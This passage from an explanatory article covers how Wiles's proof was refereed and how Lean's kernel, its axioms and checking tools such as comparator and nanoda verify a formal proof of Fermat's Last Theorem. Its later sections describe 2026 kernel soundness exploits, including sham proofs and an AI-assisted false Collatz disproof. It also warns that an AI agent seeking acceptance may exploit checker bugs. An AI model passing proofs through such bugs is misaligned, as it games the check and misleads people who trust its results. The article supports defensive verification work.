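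The journal was now the *Annals of Mathematics*. Published accounts give far less detail about its referees than about Katz and Illusie. By 31 January 1995, the *New York Times* had reported that those who had read the revised proof considered the problem solved, according to an excerpt in *NYT on Fermat Proof* (1995). The journal published the two papers that May.

This acceptance covered the new steps in the two papers, assuming that the theorems those papers cite are true. Referees do not normally recheck such theorems. Ribet's level lowering and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem had been refereed separately, as had the papers their proofs cite. Geist and colleagues describe a chain in which a theorem's correctness depends on how carefully people refereed every paper behind it.

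Wiles's paper also combines citation with omission when it establishes that the ring *R* exists, which is necessary before proving *R* = *T*. Wiles needs *R* for five sets of conditions. He credits some cases to Mazur and one to his former student Ravi Ramakrishna, and writes that the others "require minor modifications of Mazur's argument," which he does not write out. A referee could have worked through the modifications or, knowing Mazur's method well, judged that they would succeed, but the published paper does not show which happened.

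Mathematicians differ over how far to trust the literature. Geist and colleagues know some who re-prove even classical results before using them, and many who don't. Rechecking is sometimes hardly possible. They quote Thomas Hales as saying he would be lucky to work through Frederick Almgren's 1,728-page proof of a fundamental theorem in a year. Relying on published work can also lead to errors. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found that a student's doctoral result could not be true because, although the student's own calculations were right, they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

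Many mathematicians want to hear from several experts who have checked a proof before they build on it. In *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), Line Edslev Andersen, Hanne Andersen and Henrik Kragh Sørensen defend this habit. Experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each additional one makes a remaining error less likely. This is a good reason to trust Ribet's theorem, which specialists had studied closely for years by 1995, but a weaker reason to trust a lemma that only one referee has read.

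### How typical the refereeing was

Few manuscripts receive as much attention as Wiles's did. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, 87 of them editors of mathematics journals, and collected 100 technical reports. The interviewees said they spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, though some had spent 50 hours or six weeks. Katz's two months on Wiles's manuscript would come to about 350 hours at 40 hours a week.

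| | Typical paper | Wiles's manuscript in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical referees | Usually one | Six, with the manuscript divided among them |
| Time | Eight to ten hours | Two months of full-time work by Katz |
| Reading | Key steps closely, plausible parts quickly | Line by line in Katz's part |
| Referee's identity | Hidden from the author | Known to Wiles in Katz's case |

Many of the interviewees said they look for the steps the proof most depends on instead of reading line by line. An expert often knows in advance where these must be. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because the main difficulty had to be there. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and taken the second on trust because it seemed plausible. This saves time, but a referee can easily miss a mistake in a plausible passage. The gap in Wiles's proof was in a part that any expert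 would have recognized as crucial. An ordinary referee would probably have looked there too, though perhaps not for long enough to find the problem.

The editors also hold authors responsible for their own proofs. One editor put the author's share of the responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%. Referees rarely find an error that destroys a result. They much more often ask for missing details, as Katz did at first.

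In March 2009, Geist and colleagues had asked 27 editors what they expected of referees, nine each from journals they considered top, middle and lower level. Thirteen replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, the editors rated checking correctness at 4.5 on average, slightly below judging novelty at 4.7. Of the eleven who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six chose all proofs in detail and five chose some. The time editors expected a referee to spend on correctness ranged from 5 to 80 hours.

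The editors' estimates of the share of referees who check correctness well averaged 52%, with 61% at top journals and 43% at middle ones. These are impressions from a handful of people, not measured error rates, but they suggest that even editors who want a full check do not count on getting one. Greiffenhagen also summarizes two other small studies, a survey of 54 mathematicians and interviews with seven. Both found that referees often leave some details unchecked.

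Geist and colleagues also tried a more objective measure, how often referees agree. They used a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when referees agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Since most mathematics papers have only one referee, the data came from conferences, only one of them purely mathematical. The mathematics conference scored 0.78, and seven theoretical computer science conferences scored between 0.20 and 0.56. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13.

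Referees can agree more without finding more errors, because they score a paper for interest as well as correctness, and two referees can agree about a proof that neither has checked. Löwe, one of the three authors, later concluded that this kind of data cannot show whether mathematical knowledge is exceptionally secure.

### Checking after publication

According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, people usually find mistakes in published papers when they try to use a result or prove it another way. Often the author finds them. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses may never be found.

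Many mathematicians used Wiles's proof. Faltings had given several talks on it by the time his account appeared in July 1995. The account left out some details, and he joked in it that bored specialists could find and correct his mistakes. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor went much further in the exposition that Claude's agents later followed. They reviewed the background and then proved Wiles's main theorem in detail, so they had to work out again what each step needs.

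Simplifying the proof also tested it. Wiles's test for *R* = *T* applies to Gorenstein rings, which have a special symmetry, so he had to show that his rings were Gorenstein. Hendrik Lenstra found that the test works for a wider class of rings, so a proof doesn't need the Gorenstein condition at this step. A mistake in Wiles's argument for that condition would then no longer invalidate his use of the test.

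Mathematicians made the most demanding use of Wiles's proof when they tried to prove a more general result. Wiles's theorem covers only semistable elliptic curves, but the original conjecture covers all elliptic curves with rational coefficients. Darmon (2007), in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*, reports that Christophe Breuil, Conrad, Diamond and Taylor announced a proof of the full conjecture six years after the Cambridge lectures. Wikipedia's *Modularity theorem* dates the proof itself to 2001.

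They could not rely on Wiles's theorem without examining its proof, because the theorem covers only semistable curves. They had to extend his techniques to cases where his assumptions fail, which meant knowing where the original argument uses each assumption and why. This work would have had a good chance of exposing a hidden error in the method. It was a more searching test than ordinary refereeing, but it was not completely independent, because three of the four had also helped with the 1995 papers.

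## What Lean's kernel checks and how far it can be trusted

Lean's kernel computes a proof term's type by fixed rules and accepts the term only if that type matches the statement. Unlike refereeing, this check doesn't involve judging whether an author's explanation of a doubtful step is good enough.

### Statements as types

In Lean, statements are types and proofs are terms, so each way of combining statements corresponds to a way of building data. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains this correspondence for programmers.

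| Statement | A proof of it |
|---|---|
| *p* ∧ *q* (*p* and *q*) | A pair: a proof of *p* and a proof of *q* |
| *p* ∨ *q* (*p* or *q*) | A proof of one of them, with a label for which one |
| *p* → *q* (*p* implies *q*) | A function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q* |
| ∀ *n*, *P*(*n*) (for all *n*) | A function that turns any *n* into a proof of *P*(*n*) |
| ∃ *n*, *P*(*n*) (there is an *n*) | A pair: a particular *n* and a proof of *P*(*n*) |
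| `False` | Nothing, because this type has no terms |

The last row matters for the kernel's reliability because a sound kernel never accepts a proof of `False`. Every statement follows from `False`, so if the kernel accepted one such proof, anyone could use it to prove anything.

### One proof, step by step

Take the theorem that *p* ∧ *q* implies *q* ∧ *p*. Its proof is a function that swaps the two parts of a pair:

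```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

`Prop` is the type of all statements, and `h` is the pair. (Lean would also print an @ before each `And` rule to show that every input is written out.) The term uses three rules from Lean's core library.

| Rule | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `And.left` | *a* ∧ *b* → *a* | Takes the first part of a pair |
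| `And.right` | *a* ∧ *b* → *b* | Takes the second part of a pair |
| `And.intro` | *a* → *b* → *a* ∧ *b* | Makes a pair from a proof of *a* and a proof of *b* |

The two letters after each rule's name replace *a* and *b*. The kernel then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It assumes that *p* and *q* are statements and that *h* has type *p* ∧ *q*.
2. `And.right p q` has type *p* ∧ *q* → *q*. Its input must have type *p* ∧ *q*, and *h* does, so `And.right p q h` has type *q*.
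3. In the same way, `And.left p q h` has type *p*.
4. `And.intro q p` has type *q* → *p* → *q* ∧ *p*. It needs a proof of *q* and then a proof of *p*, which are the terms from steps 2 and 3. The result has type *q* ∧ *p*.
5. The kernel turns the assumptions from step 1 back into inputs. The whole term has type ∀ *p* *q*, *p* ∧ *q* → *q* ∧ *p*.
6. This is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

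Now suppose the author forgets to swap and writes `And.left` and `And.right` in each other's places. At step 4, `And.intro q p` needs a proof of *q* but receives a proof of *p*. Since *p* and *q* could be any two statements, no calculation will make them equal, and the kernel rejects the term.

The author might try to fix this by changing `And.intro q p` to `And.intro p q`. The first five steps now succeed, but the term's type is *p* ∧ *q* → *p* ∧ *q*. The term is a correct proof of a different theorem, so the comparison in step 6 fails.

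Proof terms are usually far longer than this one. *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner 2026), a discussion thread started by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, includes the example *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1. Its proof in Lean source is the single word `rfl`, but the file that a separate checker reads for it has 572 lines, including the definitions the proof depends on.

### Equality and definitions

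The comparison in step 6 can be much harder than it was here, because two types can look different and still count as the same, as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 do. The kernel unfolds definitions and calculates until the two sides agree or no steps remain. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, lists the core of the job as inference (finding a term's type), reduction (calculating) and definitional equality (deciding whether two terms count as the same).

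Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. The statement "there is a natural number less than 3" has one proof that contains the number 0 and another that contains 1. Since Lean treats these proofs as equal, 0 would equal 1 if a term could extract the number from each. The kernel therefore has to block such extractions.

Checking definitions is a separate task. Mathematicians define many objects inductively, by listing the ways to build them. The natural numbers, for example, consist of 0 and the successor of each natural number. Lean uses such a definition to derive a recursor, a rule for proving statements by induction and defining functions that call themselves.

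Recursive functions need care because a definition such as *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n*) + 1 would let us subtract *f*(*n*) from both sides and get 0 = 1. *Inductive Types*, a chapter of the Lean reference manual, explains that Lean translates recursive functions into uses of recursors. The kernel then only has to check the types of those uses and needs no separate test of whether a function finishes.

### Why nobody has to trust the 13 million lines

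Like a faulty tactic, an AI agent that has misunderstood the mathematics will normally produce a term of the wrong type. If the term has the right type, it is a proof, however confused the agent's reasoning was.

When a term uses an earlier theorem, the kernel looks up only that theorem's type, as it did for `And.left`, because it has already checked the theorem's proof. Wiles's referees relied on other referees for the theorems he cited, but the kernel checks every theorem that Claude's proof depends on.

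All of this assumes that the kernel is sound. A proof of `False` under one card could make every card above it worthless, including the top one. An agent stuck on one hard card among thousands might find a kernel bug that closes it. This is a more realistic danger than a deliberate attempt to fake Fermat's Last Theorem, since a working exploit can fit on a page and a forger would have little reason to write 13 million lines.

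Lean's kernel is sound only if its rules never lead to a contradiction and its code follows those rules correctly. The evidence that the rules are consistent is much better than the evidence that the code follows them.

### Whether the rules are consistent

The usual argument that the rules are consistent translates them into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes a member of its type's set. A true statement becomes a set with one member, which fits proof irrelevance, and a false statement becomes the empty set. One then shows that whenever the terms a rule starts from belong to their types' sets, the term it produces does too. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, so there can't be one.

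Mario Carneiro, a computer scientist at Chalmers University, worked out such an interpretation for Lean. It assumes that standard set theory is consistent when combined with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. An assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system like Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports progress on formalizing Lean's rules, but the work is unfinished. The bugs found in 2026 were all in the program rather than in the rules.

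### The sham proof of January 2026

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January, gives a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Its code passes the kernel's fast routine for natural-number arithmetic an object in memory that is labelled as a natural number but has contents no natural number could have. According to the routine, this object is neither greater than a certain 19-digit number nor less than or equal to it. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Nothing looked suspicious in Lean's list of axioms for the result.

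Lean did not check whether the object was a valid number. Whether this counts as a bug is debatable. Henrik Böving, who works on the checking tool comparator, replied to Hanson that the ordinary Lean program is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts to be fast. He said that no kernel can inspect every piece of memory it reads, so anyone with reason to suspect a proof should check it elsewhere.

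Two rechecking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, also accepted the sham proof. SafeVerify loads Lean's compiled files straight into memory, which left the faulty object unchanged. Comparator writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the object into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296 and made the proof fail.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Hanson had found this trick by thinking about simpler ones. Within months, people were using AI to look for kernel bugs. Tristan Stérin did so in March with Claude Opus 4.6, and in July Patrick Hulin found a bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

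Hulin's bug was a missing check for leftover variables. In the swap proof, *h* has meaning only inside the function that introduces it. A finished definition with a leftover *h* would rely on an assumption that nobody has proved. The kernel checked for leftover variables in ordinary definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, which fixed the bug on 22 July, an attacker needed to run hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already fool Lean in more direct ways.

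The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number *N* and keep replacing it by *N*/2 when it is even and by 3*N* + 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an external checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

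Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the bug in an August postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which contain themselves inside another type. An example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel replaces the inner type (here, the list of trees) with an auxiliary one.

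Some types have a phantom parameter, an input that appears in none of their data. The replacement dropped this parameter, so the kernel never checked the term supplied for it. An invalid term there could lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's normal front end would have caught it, but Kumar's code sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel did not, but its older versions had an unrelated gap. A term that takes a part out of a structure includes the name of the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. The Collatz proof put a term that exploited this gap in the position that Lean's kernel did not check.

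Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it had a fix a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The security company VulnCheck, in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected.

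### The fixes of August and September

The Collatz affair led Lean's developers to review the kernel more thoroughly. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed several further problems. One was that the kernel didn't account for some types that might turn out to be statements, which have to obey stricter rules.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more routes to `False`. Lean 4.33.1 closed them on 21 August:

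- **Remembered comparisons.** To save time, the kernel put terms it had found equal into groups. If *A* equals *B* and *B* equals *C*, then *A* and *C* ended up in one group. But the kernel's equality test misses some true equalities, so it could reject *A* = *C* when asked directly and accept it after the other two comparisons. An attacker could use these shifting answers to obtain a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed.
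- **Extracting data from proofs.** The kernel must not let a term extract the number from a proof that some number exists, so it has to know which types are statements. When its calculation got stuck, it answered "not a statement" and skipped the safeguard. It should have rejected the term.
- **An overflowing counter.** Lean counts how many places use each object in memory. Nothing stopped this 32-bit counter from overflowing. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the kernel read memory that it had already released.

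The same release addressed a weakness in GMP, a third-party library that Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. GMP is part of the trusted base, though few people who say they trust "only the kernel" would think of it.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another sham proof of the theorem, but it exploited a string function, not the kernel.

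According to Lean's notes on version 4.34.0, Selsam's three exploits need deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten mathematicians who compile only their own work. The same is true of the January trick and the July bugs, and no published theorem is known to have relied on any of them by accident. This is reassuring for Mathlib, which was mostly written by people with no wish to deceive anyone.

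Kernel bugs are a greater concern for proofs by AI agents. An agent trying to produce a proof that the checker accepts has no built-in reason to prefer valid mathematics to a proof that exploits a bug, and the Collatz disproof shows that AI-assisted work can end up relying on one. It makes sense to check these proofs as if an adversary had written them.

### How comparator works

Lean's developers built comparator for this situation, originally to judge AI entries in a mathematics competition. A sound kernel is not enough on its own, because a statement can mean something other than what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which + on the natural numbers is redefined as multiplication. Lean then displays the statement 1 + 0 = 0, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof of it, since 1 times 0 is 0.

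Comparator therefore starts from two files. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, with the theorem's statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof. The other file holds the proposed solution. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes the procedure:

1. Build each file in a sandbox, which limits what hostile code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. Export both results as text.
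3. Compare the two statements, together with every definition they use. Rute's redefined + would fail here.
4. Check that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Run the complete exported proof through the kernel again, and through nanoda as well if the user asks for it.

The guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and nobody has already compiled the solution on the same machine, since compiling it could have let it tamper with the challenge. The kernel must also be correct. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct, because a false proof would have to pass both.

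The bugs of July and August provide a test of these defenses.

| Fixed in | What the kernel failed to check | How the defenses did |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Stray variables in opaque declarations | Comparator was not affected |
| 4.32.2 | Terms in phantom parameters | Comparator with Lean's kernel alone failed; nanoda caught it only in an up-to-date version |
| 4.33.0 | Types that might be statements | Comparator alone failed; adding nanoda helped |
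| 4.33.1 | Consistency of remembered comparisons | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 4.33.1 | Whether a stuck type was a statement | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 4.33.1 | Overflow of the memory counter | Nanoda was not affected |

Adding nanoda as a second checker clearly helped, but it failed once because of its own bug and once by accepting the same false proof as Lean's kernel. Lean's developers believe a third checker, Lean4Lean, would have rejected that proof.

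### Lean4Lean and the Lean Kernel Arena

Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a proof checker for Lean, in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because the program is written in Lean, it is also possible to prove theorems about it, and Carneiro has proved parts of the kernel correct. The work uncovered one soundness bug. Using Lean to verify a checker for Lean is somewhat circular, although a kernel bug could hide an error in the verification only if it affected that particular proof.

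Lean4Lean is a weaker check than nanoda for another reason. Its page on the Lean Kernel Arena says that it derives directly from the official kernel's code and is "not really an independent implementation." That is why it had the phantom parameter bug.

Breitner launched the Arena in January 2026 to test checkers against each other. Each checker reads the same exported proofs and has to accept the valid ones and reject the invalid ones. The smallest tests contain a single mistake, such as a theorem that cites itself as its own proof, and the largest valid test is Mathlib. The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, because wrongly rejecting a valid proof is inconvenient but does not let a false theorem through.

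The Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers in February. By late November it listed 36 entries, including programs in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and assembly language, and tested them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs.

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Computing time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| Nanoda | 97 | 148 | 16.0 minutes |
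| Lean4Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |

Fifteen of the 36 entries reject all 97 invalid proofs, and nine accept at least one. Developers fix their checkers when a test exposes a mistake, so a checker with a perfect score may still have bugs that these tests don't catch.

The 36 entries are also not all independent. Some are versions of the same program, and Lean Kernel Arena describes sonanoda, an experimental checker, as a fork of nanoda. As Breitner has pointed out, developers have little besides the official kernel to guide them in deciding what a checker should do. If they treat its behavior as the specification, they may reproduce its mistakes even when they write all the code themselves.

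After each fix to the kernel, anyone can recheck all of Mathlib in about half an hour. Nobody can recheck the refereed literature this way when a referee's method turns out to be faulty.

### How much a kernel should do

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, objected to large kernels in his response to the Collatz disproof, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He wrote that he was not gloating, since Isabelle and many other systems have had soundness bugs too.

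The kernel of Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, handles only a fairly simple logic. When a user defines a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs the trees from simpler objects and proves their properties through the kernel, one step at a time. If that program has a bug, a proof fails. In Lean, the kernel processes the definition and generates the recursor itself, so a bug in the same kind of code can lead the kernel to accept a false theorem.

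Events in 2026 partly support this criticism. The Collatz disproof exploited the code for nested inductive types, and one of Selsam's exploits ended in a faulty recursor. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented every problem, because the malformed number, the overflowing counter and the errors in GMP came from fast arithmetic and memory management, which any efficient kernel needs in some form.

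De Moura relies more on having several kernels. In the postmortem he argues that independent checking still works, because the Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. According to Lean's slides from a June talk, disagreements between kernels also expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Lean's design supports independent checking by keeping a complete proof term that any other program can check. Isabelle normally discards the details of a proof once its kernel has approved each step.

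Within a month of the Collatz disproof, nanoda and Lean's kernel had accepted the same false proof, so de Moura's argument is weaker than it was in July. But the August fixes moved Lean partway toward Paulson's position. Since version 4.33.1, the kernel has checked the type of each recursor it generates and confirmed that each computation rule gives a result of the right type.

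## The three axioms the proof rests on

The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so even a perfect kernel can't protect against a false axiom. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, gives a two-line example that declares an axiom of type `False` and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses three axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. They express principles that most mathematicians use without noticing.

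### propext: equivalent statements are equal

```
propext {a b : Prop} : (a ↔ b) → a = b
```

Here *a* and *b* are statements, and *a* ↔ *b* means that each implies the other. When that holds, the axiom makes *a* and *b* equal. For example, "*P* or `False`" is true exactly when *P* is, so the two are equal, and Lean can replace one with the other inside any larger statement.

The axiom fits the translation of Lean into set theory, which turns any two equivalent statements into the same set.

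Lean's textbook treats a set of numbers as a function that takes each number *n* to the statement that *n* belongs to the set. For example, one set contains all *n* such that *n* is even, and another contains all *n* such that *n*² is even. For each *n* the two membership statements are equivalent, so `propext` makes them equal, and the two functions agree on every input. Proving that the sets are equal also requires function extensionality, the principle that functions which agree on every input are equal. Lean derives this principle from the next axiom.

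### Quot.sound: related elements become equal

```
Quot.sound {x y : α} : r x y → Quot.mk r x = Quot.mk r y
```

Here *r* is a relation on a type α, and `r x y` means that *r* relates *x* to *y*. Mathematicians often treat different objects as the same. For example, day 4 and day 11 count as the same if only the day of the week matters. Let α be the natural numbers, and let *r* relate two numbers when they leave the same remainder on division by 7. Then `Quot.mk r 4` is the class of 4 in a new type, called a quotient. Since *r* relates 4 and 11, the axiom makes their classes equal.

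Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* explains why the other parts of the quotient construction don't count as axioms. Without `Quot.sound`, the other parts would still work if the quotient were the original type with no elements identified.

One part of the construction, `Quot.lift`, turns a function on numbers into a function on classes. It requires a proof that the function gives equal values for related numbers. The question "is *n* divisible by 7?" meets this condition, but "is *n* greater than 5?" does not, because the answer is no for 4 and yes for 11. If Lean allowed the second question, "no" would equal "yes", because 4 and 11 belong to the same class.

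Function extensionality now follows. Among the functions from one type to another, we relate two when they agree on every input. `Quot.lift` lets us map each class back to a function, and this map sends the class of *f* to *f* itself. If *f* and *g* agree on every input, `Quot.sound` makes their classes equal, so the map sends both classes to the same function and *f* = *g*.

### Classical.choice: an element of any nonempty type

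```
Classical.choice {α : Sort u} : Nonempty α → α
```

`Nonempty α` is the statement that α has at least one element. Given a proof of it, the axiom supplies an element of α.

The axiom of choice gives a number from a proof that some number exists. This is compatible with the kernel's ban on extracting the number the proof contains, because choice gives the same number for every proof of the same statement. Lean has no rule for computing that number, so a definition that uses choice to produce data must be marked `noncomputable`.

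The textbook uses choice to reverse a function *f* that never takes the same value twice. The reverse function *g* sends *b* to the *a* for which *f*(*a*) = *b*, if there is one, and to a fixed default otherwise. If *f* doubles natural numbers and the default is 0, then *g*(6) = 3 and *g*(7) = 0. Here *g* is easy to calculate, but for an arbitrary *f* there is no general way to find *a* or even to tell whether it exists. The definition therefore uses choice twice, once to decide whether there is an *a* and once to pick it.

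### How the law of excluded middle follows

The law of excluded middle states that *p* ∨ ¬*p* holds for every statement *p*. Lean's basic rules don't supply this, because a proof of "*p* or *q*" has to contain a proof of one of the two.

Mathematicians use the law of excluded middle to split proofs into cases. Wiles's argument treats elliptic curves with an irreducible mod 3 representation separately from those with a reducible one, and the law guarantees that every curve falls into one of the two cases. The overall argument by contradiction doesn't need the law, because in Lean *x* ≠ *y* means that *x* = *y* implies `False`. Deriving a contradiction from a solution of Fermat's equation is therefore a direct proof of the theorem.

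Lean's proof of excluded middle uses an argument called Diaconescu's theorem. Let *p* be any statement, and define two sets of statements:

- *U* contains every statement *x* such that *x* = `True` or *p* holds.
- *V* contains every statement *x* such that *x* = `False` or *p* holds.

The argument then has four steps:

1. *U* contains `True` and *V* contains `False`, so neither set is empty. Use choice to pick a member *u* of *U* and a member *v* of *V*.
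2. By the definitions of the sets, either *p* holds, or *u* = `True` and *v* = `False`. So either *p* holds or *u* ≠ *v*.
3. Suppose *p* holds. Then every statement belongs to both sets, so *U* = *V* by `propext` and function extensionality. Choice picks the same member from equal sets, so *u* = *v*.
4. Therefore, if *u* ≠ *v*, then *p* is false. Combined with step 2, this means that either *p* holds or ¬*p* does.

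The argument uses all three axioms, because function extensionality depends on `Quot.sound`. One ordinary proof by cases is therefore enough to put all three on a theorem's axiom list, as *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) shows with a small example. Almost any substantial theorem of classical mathematics will have the same list as Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Reading the output of #print axioms

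The editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof cites a lemma that contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` is a better test because it follows the proof through every theorem and definition it uses and lists all the axioms it finds. Lean's guide to validating proofs explains how to read the result.

| Entry in the list | What it means |
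|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | The proof uses Lean's standard axioms. |
| `sorryAx` | Some part of the proof is missing. |
| A name containing `_native` | The proof trusts the result of a calculation by compiled code. |
| Any other name | Somebody declared an extra axiom. |

The axiom `sorryAx` supplies an element of any type, including `False`, so one forgotten `sorry` deep inside a proof leaves the final theorem unproved.

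Names containing `_native` usually come from the `native_decide` tactic. Suppose a proof needs the sum of the numbers from 0 to 1,000. The kernel can work this out by its own rules, but it is slow on long calculations. The tactic compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and declares the result as an axiom, in this case that the sum is 500,500. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler being correct, and the compiler is a much larger program than the kernel.

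Until 2026, Lean recorded all such calculations under the same general axioms. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced that each calculation would get its own axiom, so that a reader can see exactly what the proof takes on trust. Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`, according to a comment by Kim Morrison in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025).

### The sham proof with a fourth axiom

The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 shows why this matters. It relied on a bug in the Lean function that extracts part of a string. The example used this function to extract one byte from the string "a truly marvelous proof", starting at a position far beyond the string's end. The function's definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

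Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it contained Fermat's famous phrase. Together these results imply that an empty string equals a nonempty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The blue check marks duly appeared. But `#print axioms` gave this list:

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
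```

The fourth entry reveals the trick in the sham proof. Anthropic reports only the first three entries for Claude's proof, so a reader who applies the same test to both proofs will accept Claude's and reject the other.

Trail of Bits found the bug while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the compiled function about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

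The test detects only extra axioms. The sham proof of January 2026 exploited the kernel itself, and its list of axioms was normal.

### The strength that the list leaves out

Type theorists use the word "axiom" more narrowly than other mathematicians do. In Boldt's discussion thread *What can we prove* (2025), Hanson explains that they mean an assumption with no built-in rule for calculating with it. Lean's other assumptions are part of its rules, which `#print axioms` doesn't list. For example, Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the natural numbers, has an axiom that 0 does not come after any number. In Lean this follows from the rules for inductive types.

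Much of Lean's strength comes from its rules about universes. Types in Lean have types of their own: ℕ has type `Type`, which has type `Type 1`, which has type `Type 2`, and so on. These levels are called universes. Translating Lean into set theory turns each universe into a set so large that applying the usual operations to its members, such as taking the set of all subsets, never produces anything outside it.

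The size of such a set is called an inaccessible cardinal. ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, cannot prove that one exists unless ZFC is inconsistent. All the axioms of ZFC hold inside such a set, so a proof in ZFC that one exists would let ZFC prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

In a 2019 thesis, Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent provided that, for each number *n*, ZFC with *n* inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner gives the converse, so Lean's theory and this extension of ZFC are equiconsistent, meaning that if one contains a contradiction, so does the other. The thesis predates Lean 4, and Carneiro notes in the Lean4Lean paper that the thesis's proof no longer applies directly because Lean 4 changed how nested inductive types and structures work. Sebastian Ullrich's dissertation covers some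 of the changes.

The axiom list does not show this strength. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, assumes excluded middle and proves in Lean that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Lean's axiom list for the theorem is nevertheless empty, because excluded middle is a hypothesis of the theorem and the rest of the strength comes from the type theory. The proof needs only `Prop` and two universes above it. Before this result, it was natural to expect Lean without choice to be much weaker than ZF.

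### How much one has to believe

Accepting Fermat's Last Theorem on the basis of a Lean proof requires believing only that Lean's theory is consistent, not that inaccessible cardinals exist. If the theorem were false, some *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* would satisfy the equation, and Lean could confirm this by arithmetic. Together with the formal proof, that calculation would give a proof of `False`, so Lean's theory would be inconsistent.

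This argument doesn't work for every statement about numbers. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and no single calculation could refute it. A consistent theory might therefore prove it even if it were false. Consistent theories can prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is added.

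*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean's theory and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is a statement about natural numbers, so a Lean proof of it guarantees that a proof in this set theory exists.

The step from Lean to set theory relies on Carneiro's 2019 model and has been proved only on paper. Bresolin and Mamino have formalized the opposite direction in Lean, and they suggest their method could lead to a program that translates Lean proofs into set-theoretic proofs that other software could check.

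### Did Wiles's proof use universes?

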